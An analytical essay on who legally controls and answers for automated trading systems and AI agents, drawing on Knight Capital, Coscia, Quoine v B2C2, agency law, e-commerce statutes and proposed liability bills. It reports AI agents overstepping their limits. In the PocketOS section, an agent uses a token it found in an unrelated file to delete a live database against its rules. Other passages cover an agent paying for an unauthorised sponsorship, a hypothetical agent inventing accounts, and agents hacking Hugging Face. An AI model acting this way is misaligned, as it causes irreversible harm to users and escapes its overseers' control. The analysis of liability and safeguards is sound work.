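Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had limits and a signed certificate when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. A function called Power Peg had once done part of this work. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once the parent order was filled, without retesting the function.

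In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag, or on-off marker, that had formerly activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders long after each parent order was filled.

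Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which then began running Power Peg as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stocks that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

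Knight did have a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but it had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Its monitoring screen showed the positions but not the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The limit was in effect an instruction to whoever was watching the screen, who had to remember it and act on it.

It is hard to say who controlled the orders during those 45 minutes. The customers had placed 212 orders and had not asked for the 4 million trades that followed. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. Somebody could presumably have disconnected the router, but Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to do that. The reused flag, the old code, the missing counter and the missed server together determined what the router did, but nobody had chosen that configuration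 or knew it existed.

Nobody controlled the orders if configuration means choosing the settings, but Knight controlled them throughout if configuration means having the exclusive power to change the settings. The second definition is easier to apply, although under it, Knight counts as in control even while it was making things worse because it misunderstood its own system.

The SEC did not have to choose between these readings because it charged Knight with failing to have adequate controls, which made the absence of control the violation rather than a defence. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight remained bound by most of the other trades.

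Rule 15c3-5 requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. A correctly worded certificate would have been no more useful as a warning, because Knight had never considered in its reviews what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC thought that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode. A throttle on repeated executions, like the one in RTS 6, would probably have stopped it early.

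### Finding a state of mind in the code

Some legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended. When software places the orders, courts have looked for that knowledge or intention at the time somebody decided how the software would behave.

*United States v. Coscia* concerned spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone trades against it. In 2011, the futures trader Michael Coscia hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two trading programs. To buy cheaply, a program placed a small order to buy and then large orders to sell, which made other traders expect the price to fall. When somebody sold to Coscia at the lower price, the program cancelled the large orders. It then reversed the process to sell at a profit, all within a fraction of a second.

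Coscia did not choose the individual orders, so prosecutors had to prove intent from the design. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set number of milliseconds, when the small order filled, or when any part of a large order filled. The last condition is particularly damaging because a trader who wants to sell does not withdraw the offer as soon as a buyer appears. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders filled, compared with 0.08% of the large ones.

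Coscia argued that honest traders also use orders that cancel themselves under certain conditions. The federal appeals court in Chicago answered in 2017 that honest traders want those orders to fill unless the condition arises, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to fill. The court upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence.

The person who writes the code may not share the customer's intention. In 2019, prosecutors tried Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built software for the spoofer Navinder Sarao. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and the government dropped them. Configuration can be good evidence of intention, but a court still has to determine whose intention it was.

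The Singapore Court of Appeal's 2020 decision in *Quoine v B2C2* concerned knowledge in contract law. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given the algorithm a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when the exchange had too few orders to calculate a normal price.

In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update them in its own software. The software lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders, which left few orders on the market. The platform then automatically closed two customers' positions by buying ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. The customers paid roughly 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

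Quoine relied on the law of unilateral mistake, under which a contract may fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. But no human on either side knew about the trades as they happened. The trial judge reasoned that the programs were deterministic, doing only what their programmers had specified, and therefore examined what Boonen knew when writing the code.

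A majority of the appeal judges agreed, though they extended the relevant period to the moment of the contract. They asked whether Boonen had known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 when data ran short and had not foreseen Quoine's failure, so the majority upheld the trades.

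Jonathan Mance, formerly a judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen immediately that something had gone badly wrong, and a human dealer could not have kept such a bargain. In Mance's view, B2C2 should not receive a windfall merely because it had automated the dealing.

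The majority's test has the advantage that a court can apply it using the code, the programmer's notes and testimony. Mance's test produces a more attractive result, but it requires a court to imagine someone watching a market where both sides had chosen to trade unmonitored. Critics of the majority have pointed out that its test favours programmers who avoid thinking about what could go wrong. It can also pick out the wrong person when a company buys its software from a vendor who has never heard of the other party.

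The test may not suit AI agents. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, especially for systems that could be said to have "a mind of their own". Boonen had typed a particular price, which a lawyer could ask about. Nobody at the hotel company typed anything about inventing accounts, so a court applying the test would probably find that the administrator knew nothing about it when configuring the agent.

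### What a deployer sets

A deployer configures an agent mainly through the system prompt, tool permissions, spending caps and credentials. The system prompt consists of instructions, so it affects what the agent tends to do but can't rule anything out. It can still be important evidence. If the hotel's prompt had told the agent to open extra accounts whenever a shop limited quantities, a prosecutor could present that instruction to a jury more easily than Coscia's code.

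Tool permissions limit an agent when the program around the model enforces them. Removing the agent's email tool stops it from sending email with that tool. But some tools are so general that they let the agent get around restrictions on the others. An agent with no "delete file" tool can still delete files if it can run commands on the computer. An agent with a web browser can send messages through any site that has a contact form.

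A spending cap is strongest when the bank or card company enforces it, because the agent cannot alter their systems. It should cover a period as well as a single payment. A cap on total spending would have stopped the hotel's agent from buying 400 kettles, but not from opening the invented accounts.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a service accepts as proof of permission. Most services check whether a token is valid and what it allows, but not why somebody is using it or whether a person or an agent sent it. An agent with a token can therefore do everything the token allows, including things the owner doesn't know it allows.

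### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking and payment software to car rental firms. The founder described the incident in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), and the hosting company, Railway, published its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The accounts largely agree on what the agent did but differ on who had left the danger in place.

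The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, it found that some login details did not match. It looked for a token that would give it access to Railway's service and found one in a file unrelated to the job. It then used the token to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the mismatch, but the volume held the real customer data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and nobody had asked for it.

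PocketOS and Cursor had both given the agent safety instructions. After deleting the volume, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, and the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface, so it hadn't literally broken that rule. Any sensible programmer would have understood that the rule's purpose also covered deleting a database, but an instruction works in a new case only if the model applies it there when it acts.

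Very little in the configuration enforced those instructions. The token gave access to everything in PocketOS's Railway account. Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. Its programming interface, through which software can act much faster than a person clicking buttons, carried them out at once without requiring confirmation.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and wrote that Railway neither warned that the token could also delete data nor offered a narrower kind. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, though the process of creating them did not make the choice obvious. Crane's complaint is still partly right, because those tokens limit where a program can act but not whether it can delete things, so none of them is limited to managing web addresses.

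Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The distinction matters morally, since Crane did not mean the agent to have the token, but it matters much less for control. The agent could read the file containing the token, and the service would accept the token, so the agent could delete the database from the moment it started work. As at Knight, nobody had chosen the dangerous combination of settings.

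News reports emphasized the agent's "confession", in which it listed the principles it had violated and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the computation that led to the command. The command, the token's permissions and the text of the rules are much better evidence.

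The damage was smaller than it first appeared. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Crane learned on 27 April that Railway had recovered the missing data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) puts the outage at more than 30 hours.

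Railway then extended the 48-hour hold to its programming interface. The change works whether or not an agent follows its instructions. Crane made a related point about Cursor's safety rules: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Fortune (2025) reported a similar change at Replit, which began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in 2025.

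According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that when AI companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails showed it doing what it had been told. PocketOS doesn't fit that description, because nobody told the agent to delete anything. Brinsa makes a more useful point for this case, which is that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded its access.

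### Configuring an agent that nobody can predict

One could argue that nobody really configures such an agent, because a setting is supposed to have a known effect, and the same system prompt can produce different actions on different occasions. If a thermostat set to 19 degrees similarly produced 19 on most nights and 30 on a few, its owner would call it broken and would not claim to control the temperature.

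The argument is right about instructions but proves less than it seems to about configuration as a whole. Knight's router was deterministic, so an engineer who knew all the facts could have predicted every order, yet it surprised everyone who worked on it. The hotel's administrator, by contrast, can't predict which kettles the agent will choose but knows that it can't spend more than the bank allows. An enforced limit gives control over the range of possible outcomes even when no one can predict which of them will occur.

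The difference grows with use. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of ignoring an instruction each time the instruction matters, and that the occasions are independent. The probability that it ignores the instruction at least once in *n* occasions is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is one in a thousand, a manager who tries the instruction twenty times will almost certainly see no failure, and the instruction will look very reliable. Over 1,000 occasions, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. That risk may be acceptable for an instruction about the tone of emails, but not for one that forbids deleting the customer database, because a single failure would mean the database is deleted.

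A deployer can estimate how much control an instruction gives by testing it. If an agent follows the instruction in all of *n* independent trials, a common statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the deployer can therefore claim a failure rate of no more than about 1%, but only in situations like those tested. PocketOS's agent failed in a situation that probably nobody would have thought to test, in which login details were mismatched and an unrelated file contained a powerful token.

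Trading regulators already require something like this. ESMA's briefing states that algorithms must be "testable and controllable" and that firms should consider retesting them after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. Linklaters' *MiFID II* notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but these requirements would suit AI agents well.

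Many agent deployers would struggle to meet them, because a developer can update the model and make earlier test results out of date. The software may also switch models during a job. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an automatic switch to a different Claude model may have contributed to the deletion in August 2026.

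A deployer can also know that agents are unpredictable. Boonen could truthfully say that he had not foreseen Quoine's failure. A company that now gives an agent a token for its live database, with only a sentence in the system prompt to protect the data, would find it harder to say that it had not foreseen a deletion. The company might not know when the agent would ignore that sentence or what the agent would do instead, but a claim of carelessness doesn't usually require knowing either.

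## Control as legal authority: agency law and named responsible persons

Under the fifth definition, a person controls a system if the law entitles them to give it orders, or if a statute, contract or register names them as responsible for it. This is true even if they have never given an order or their orders would have no effect. The hotel company's finance director has the authority to forbid the kettle purchase, and so has control in this sense even while on a plane.

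The right to give orders comes mainly from agency law, the old rules on when one person's acts count as another's. Modern statutes are the main source of rules that name a responsible person. Their drafters wanted someone to be responsible for a machine without a long inquiry into who was doing what.

### A right that nobody has to use

In agency law, one person, the principal, acts through another. Lawyers call the second person the agent, but this paragraph uses "representative" to avoid confusion with software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, one that carries a duty of loyalty. The excerpts come from a summary of American case law that courts often follow. The relationship arises when the principal shows agreement to the representative acting on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's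 control", and the representative agrees to do so.

The principal doesn't have to use that control; having the right to use it is enough. Under *Agent and Principal*, a jury instruction for federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, a representative is subject to the principal's "control or right to control the manner and means" of the work. If the hotel's owner sends a buyer to a trade fair and spends the week fishing, the buyer still represents the owner, who could have telephoned with orders at any time.

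Justia's *CACI No. 3705. Existence of “Agency” Relationship Disputed*, a set of notes for California judges, treats agency as a question of fact and puts the burden of proof on whoever asserts it. Someone who does a favour without accepting another person's right of control is not that person's representative. A contract that denies an agency relationship doesn't settle the matter, because courts look at how the parties actually dealt with each other.

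The right to control the details of the work also separates an employee from an independent contractor. An employer generally pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes on the job, but a client who hires a contractor for a result and leaves the method to them generally does not. If the hotel's own driver hits a cyclist while collecting kettles, the hotel pays, but if a courier firm's driver hits the cyclist, the firm pays. Courts also consider who supplies the tools, how skilled the work is, and whether payment is by the hour or by the job. The distinction is unclear enough that the current Restatement, as the teaching site Sophia notes, no longer defines "independent contractor".

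Contracts depend on authority instead. A representative has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to do it. They have apparent authority if the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that they may do it. Suppose the hotel privately tells its buyer never to spend more than £500 but gives the buyer business cards reading "Head of Purchasing". A shop that sells the buyer £900 worth of kettles can probably hold the hotel to the sale, because the shop had no way of knowing about the limit.

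### Why software fits badly

A software agent cannot agree to act for anyone, so it does not meet the Restatement's definition of an agent. It also has no beliefs in the ordinary legal sense, which makes actual authority hard to apply because that authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes. A human buyer who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the shop, but a program has no money to pay with. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as for any other faulty instrument.

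The AI AGENT Act, a draft US Senate bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) outlined in June, would fill one legal gap by requiring AI agents to act with a duty of loyalty to their users. A court cannot punish software for breaking a duty, so the duty would have to bind the company that provides the software.

Courts could apply agency law by analogy, but its rules give awkward results for the three invented accounts. The agent lacked actual authority because the request for forty kettles would not lead a reasonable buyer to think the hotel wanted false names. Apparent authority also fails, because the shop thought it was selling to three strangers and had no belief about the hotel. Ratification offers the shop a better argument. A principal who learns the important facts and then accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act becomes bound by it. If the hotel finds out about the accounts and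 keeps the kettles, it has probably ratified the orders, whatever control it had when the agent placed them.

### Attribution without a legal agent

Legislators dealt with automated contracts more than twenty years ago, largely by avoiding the question of whether a program can represent anyone. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, stops courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because it is electronic. Its definition of "electronic agent" covers a program "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", in whole or in part without review by an individual at the time. A program can therefore meet the definition because nobody is steering, watching or approving what it does.

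Under E-SIGN, a contract doesn't lose its force solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute doesn't identify that person, and the law firm Baker McKenzie points out that the condition leaves courts to decide when attribution is appropriate.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute adopted by every state except New York, has a similar gap. Under Ohio's version, which Trellis reproduces, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved with any kind of evidence. The official commentary fills the gap by treating an electronic agent as a tool and holding whoever uses it generally responsible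 for the results. In 1999, its drafters also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act autonomously, not just automatically, and they left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

UETA gives people more protection from their own mistakes than from their software's mistakes. A customer who types 400 instead of 40 into an automated shop may be able to cancel the order if the shop gave no chance to correct the error and the customer reports it promptly and returns the goods unused. UETA has no matching rule for a hotel whose own software agent orders 400 by mistake. The hotel would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps mainly when the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake.

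The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted by the UN's trade law commission in 2024, addresses both gaps. The parties may agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, the Model Law attributes each action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. Under a separate article on unexpected actions, the other party may not rely on an action if the person to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. This exception comes closer to the dissent in *Quoine* than to the majority's decision.

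Under these rules, the shop could probably enforce all four kettle orders. The hotel did not expect the false names, but the shop had no sign that the orders were unusual. If the agent had offered £900 for a £9 kettle, the shop could not have relied on the offer. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Still, its rule on unexpected actions is sensible because it protects an outsider who was honestly misled, but not one who knowingly exploited an obvious malfunction.

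*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known case in which a company tried to avoid responsibility for its software. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about discounted fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's policy page, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

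The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" in 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Customers had no reason to trust one page over another. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It is also weaker authority for agents that act, because the chatbot only supplied information. But the tribunal needed no evidence about who at Air Canada supervised or configured the chatbot that day. It was enough that the airline presented the chatbot to the public as its own.

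### Is the user like a contractor's client?

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that users shouldn't automatically be held responsible for everything their agents do. A client who specifies only a result generally isn't liable for a contractor's methods. Similarly, a user who gives an agent only a goal doesn't choose its methods, so Yao concludes that liability for harmful methods should fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent its abilities without adequate limits.

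In the main example, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would examine whether the product had spending caps or asked for confirmation before large commitments. If it did not, the developer, the deployer or the provider of the tool might be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unlimited power to make contracts, he would bear part of the fault.

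Yao would have courts sort cases by using the agent's log to answer four questions. Did a human set a goal? Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Did the step fall within the agent's permissions? Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible or legally binding act, without confirmation? The hotel's agent opened false accounts to get forty kettles despite a limit of ten, so the contractor rule would apply. If an agent instead pursues a new goal that nobody gave it, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons work for private purposes. The user then bears no liability, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design, even without proof of carelessness.

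Agency law counts the right to control as well as the control actually exercised, so a user who only sets a goal can still count as controlling the agent. The assistant manager could have told the agent which shop to use, forbidden it to open accounts, or interrupted it after every click. By contrast, a hotel that hires a plumber can't normally dictate each turn of the wrench. The user is more like an employer who leaves a trusted employee alone, and employers are liable for such employees' mistakes. The argument that the user lacks control is stronger where the product hides the relevant choices, because a user can't forbid a step that the screen never shows or change a setting that only the developer can reach.

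The comparison with a contractor has a more serious weakness, because a software agent, unlike a contractor, isn't a person or firm that can be held liable. The courier firm in the earlier example has its own insurance and assets, so the injured cyclist loses little when the hotel escapes liability. A software agent has no insurance or assets. Yao would hold the developer liable instead, likening it to a business that equipped a contractor with dangerous tools. But a toolmaker isn't ordinarily liable for a plumber's methods unless the tool was defective. Yao's conclusion therefore rests more on product liability than on the law of contractors, and a court would still have to decide that a missing spending cap was a defect. Treating the developer itself as the contractor works fairly well for an agent that runs on the developer's own servers, but badly for one that a hobbyist assembles from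 freely available parts.

Even hiring a human contractor doesn't always relieve a client of liability. A client can be liable for choosing a contractor carelessly, ordering the harmful act, commissioning especially dangerous work, or breaching a duty that the law doesn't let anyone delegate. A company that knows its software agent sometimes invents accounts, and uses it anyway, looks like a client who hired a builder whose walls had collapsed before.

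The distinction between employees and contractors mostly governs who pays for accidents, but the Davos example also involves a contract. An independent lawyer or estate agent can bind a client to a contract when acting within their authority, even if the client doesn't direct their methods. The better question for Heyneman is therefore whether his software agent had authority to buy a sponsorship. Asking for meetings doesn't grant that authority. Whether the organisers could reasonably have believed the agent had it would depend on what Heyneman himself had done, such as letting the agent write from his own email account with no sign that it was software.

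The opposing view is that whoever delegates a task should answer for how it turns out. In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley argues that agency law lets people act through others but ensures that they don't escape the consequences of their choices by doing so. Under this "cost-benefit internalization theory," the person who gains from using a representative also bears the costs. The theory extends easily to software. The hotel chose to automate its purchasing, saves the wages and gets the kettles, while the shop had no say in any of it.

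Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, reaches a similar result by separating two powers that people often confuse. The principal holds a mandate, which they can revoke, setting out what the agent may do on their behalf. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. A customer might hold the mandate while a vendor runs the software. The principal is responsible for the agent's behaviour as long as the mandate is in force, and the owner is responsible when there is no mandate. If the hotel withdraws the mandate on Friday but nobody switches the agent off, it can still email suppliers on Saturday, and a supplier who has dealt with it for months may reasonably believe that it still has authority.

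The opposing view is more convincing for the shop's claim against the hotel company. The shop sees four orders and can't find out whose model produced them, and the hotel can make its own claim against the developer afterwards. Yao's argument is much stronger as a defence of the assistant manager personally, who didn't choose the product, can't redesign it and gains nothing from the discount. It also has force for a consumer like Heyneman, who bought a finished product and could do little to make it safer except watch it all night.

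### Naming someone in advance

Agency law identifies a responsible person after a dispute begins, but a statute can do so beforehand. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for two such roles. The authorised self-driving entity, which could be the carmaker or the software developer, has general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect problems and respond to them. Both must have a good reputation, sound finances and the ability to do the job competently, so a regulator could in principle refuse a company that agreed to be named but did not meet these requirements.

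Under a 2018 British statute, when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Parliament gave insurers this duty, even though they don't control the car, because they have money and are easy to find.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't designate a responsible person. According to Baker McKenzie, the statute preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the shop sued in California, neither the hotel nor the developer could defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. The hotel could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the false accounts, and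 the developer could argue that the hotel had ignored its warnings. Evidence about who could have prevented the harm therefore remains useful.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar position. Brinsa reports that at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Ferguson promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and proposed using the agency's existing powers. He suggested that one of these, its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches, could extend to AI developers. His remarks describe what he intends to do, and no rule or court decision supports them.

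Developers would not necessarily be liable for everything an agent does. In a 2024 dissent, Ferguson objected to the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing service with a tool that could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson thought the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. Under that approach, liability would depend on what a developer knew and did, not merely on its name being on the product.

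Members of Congress have proposed several rules, but none has passed. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and impose criminal and civil liability. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for running an agent while knowing that it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

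Accounts of the bill's status differ. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced it. A day later, LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported that they had announced plans to introduce it, and the opening of Hawley's press release, reposted by Targeted News Service, also uses the word "announced". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's call for new AI regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party.

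Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. This rule is much closer to pure designation than the Hawley-Murphy bill is. Under either proposal, a court would need to establish who developed the agent and what harm it caused, but under the senators' bill it would also have to examine the safeguards and what the developer knew.

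Other drafts divide responsibility differently. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 focuses on developers but, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, makes a deployer liable if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft from March that would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Stanciuc reports that it is unclear under existing law whether a model's maker or its business customer is liable when an agent causes harm.

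### What designation achieves

A designated person gives the victim somebody to sue, ideally somebody with money. Designation can also make accidents rarer. A company that must pay for harm has a reason to take a precaution whenever

*B < p × L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is the probability of the loss it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that loss. Suppose a confirmation step costs £2,000 a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a £500,000 loss. The expected saving is £5,000, so a company that would have to pay for the loss should buy the step, even if no regulator has thought of it.

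The reasoning fails if the company can't pay. A business with only £100,000 to lose saves an expected £1,000 by adding the step, so it is better off skipping the step and closing down if there is a disaster. Britain's requirement of sound finances addresses this problem, as would compulsory insurance. A law that made "the developer" liable without either requirement could place liability on a company with few assets.

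Designating a responsible person also fails if that person can't take any precautions. Suppose the hotel company registers its night manager as the "controller" of the purchasing agent but gives the manager no access to the agent's settings. The threat of liability gives the manager a reason to ask for more pay or refuse the post, but it doesn't change the agent. An organisation is usually a better choice, because it can hire engineers, negotiate with suppliers or stop using the product. The FAA's proposed drone rule similarly moves responsibility from the pilot to the operating company.

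Designating a responsible person therefore works best when that person has power over the system or can acquire it, but being named is not evidence of that power. Relying on designation alone is acceptable in a rule about who pays, since the rule's purpose is to place the loss on somebody, but it is unfair in a rule about who deserves punishment.

### Crimes that nobody intended

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. A person who deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime is not especially difficult to prosecute, because the law treats them much like someone who sends an unwitting messenger to collect stolen goods. Coscia, for example, went to prison for trades that a program placed. The law has a gap when software does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but no human intended it.

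This gap appeared when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published accounts of the incident. Ohm said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

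Under American federal law, a company can be convicted of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, because the law attributes the employee's act and state of mind to the company. A software agent isn't an employee, and the law doesn't recognise it as having a state of mind to attribute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute, requires intentional access without permission. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. No human at OpenAI had asked the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, formerly head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that they "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present law.

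Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, told Johnson that this excuse should be accepted only at first. The first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it hadn't known they were capable of it, but Kajunju thinks no company can say that after a second, third or fourth incident.

Kajunju is right about the risk, but knowing that something may happen is different from knowing that it is happening. If a company runs thousands of tests, each with a small chance of causing a break-in, at least one break-in is almost certain, but the company can't predict which test will cause it or who the victim will be. Criminal courts have usually not treated this kind of statistical knowledge as knowledge of a particular act. A construction firm knows that some workers will be hurt over enough large projects, but that doesn't mean it knowingly hurts them. Repeated incidents are better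 evidence of recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Under the present statute, recklessness about the damage is enough for one of the offences, but the access itself must still be intentional. The "should have known" test for developers in the Hawley-Murphy bill would require even less than recklessness.

The Houston law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes from Bloomberg, says that under current law an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it "and yet no one could be liable". That seems largely correct for criminal liability, but victims may still have civil claims for carelessness, which don't require anyone to have intended the break-in. Ohm's proposal, as LaCasse reports it, would strengthen these claims by letting people sue developers and deployers over agents' cyberattacks, and by making those companies strictly liable when such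 an attack causes death or serious physical injury.

American courts can convict a responsible person who intended no wrongdoing. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore food warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation and that he failed to do so, but not that he meant to store contaminated food. His fine totaled $250, and courts tolerate convictions without a guilty mind partly because such penalties are small.

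The Court also allowed executives to argue that they were "powerless" to prevent the violation. A similar offence for AI agents could start by treating the person named on the register as responsible, but if that person were a night manager with no access to the agent's settings, they would have a defence.

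## What makes human control more than a formality

A company can satisfy many rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve the software's output before it takes effect. If the employee approves everything, no person is actually making the decisions. Lawmakers and regulators have responded by asking for "meaningful" involvement or "effective" oversight. These terms add a requirement only if an inspector can check for something more than whether the process includes an approval step.

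### Decisions based "solely" on software

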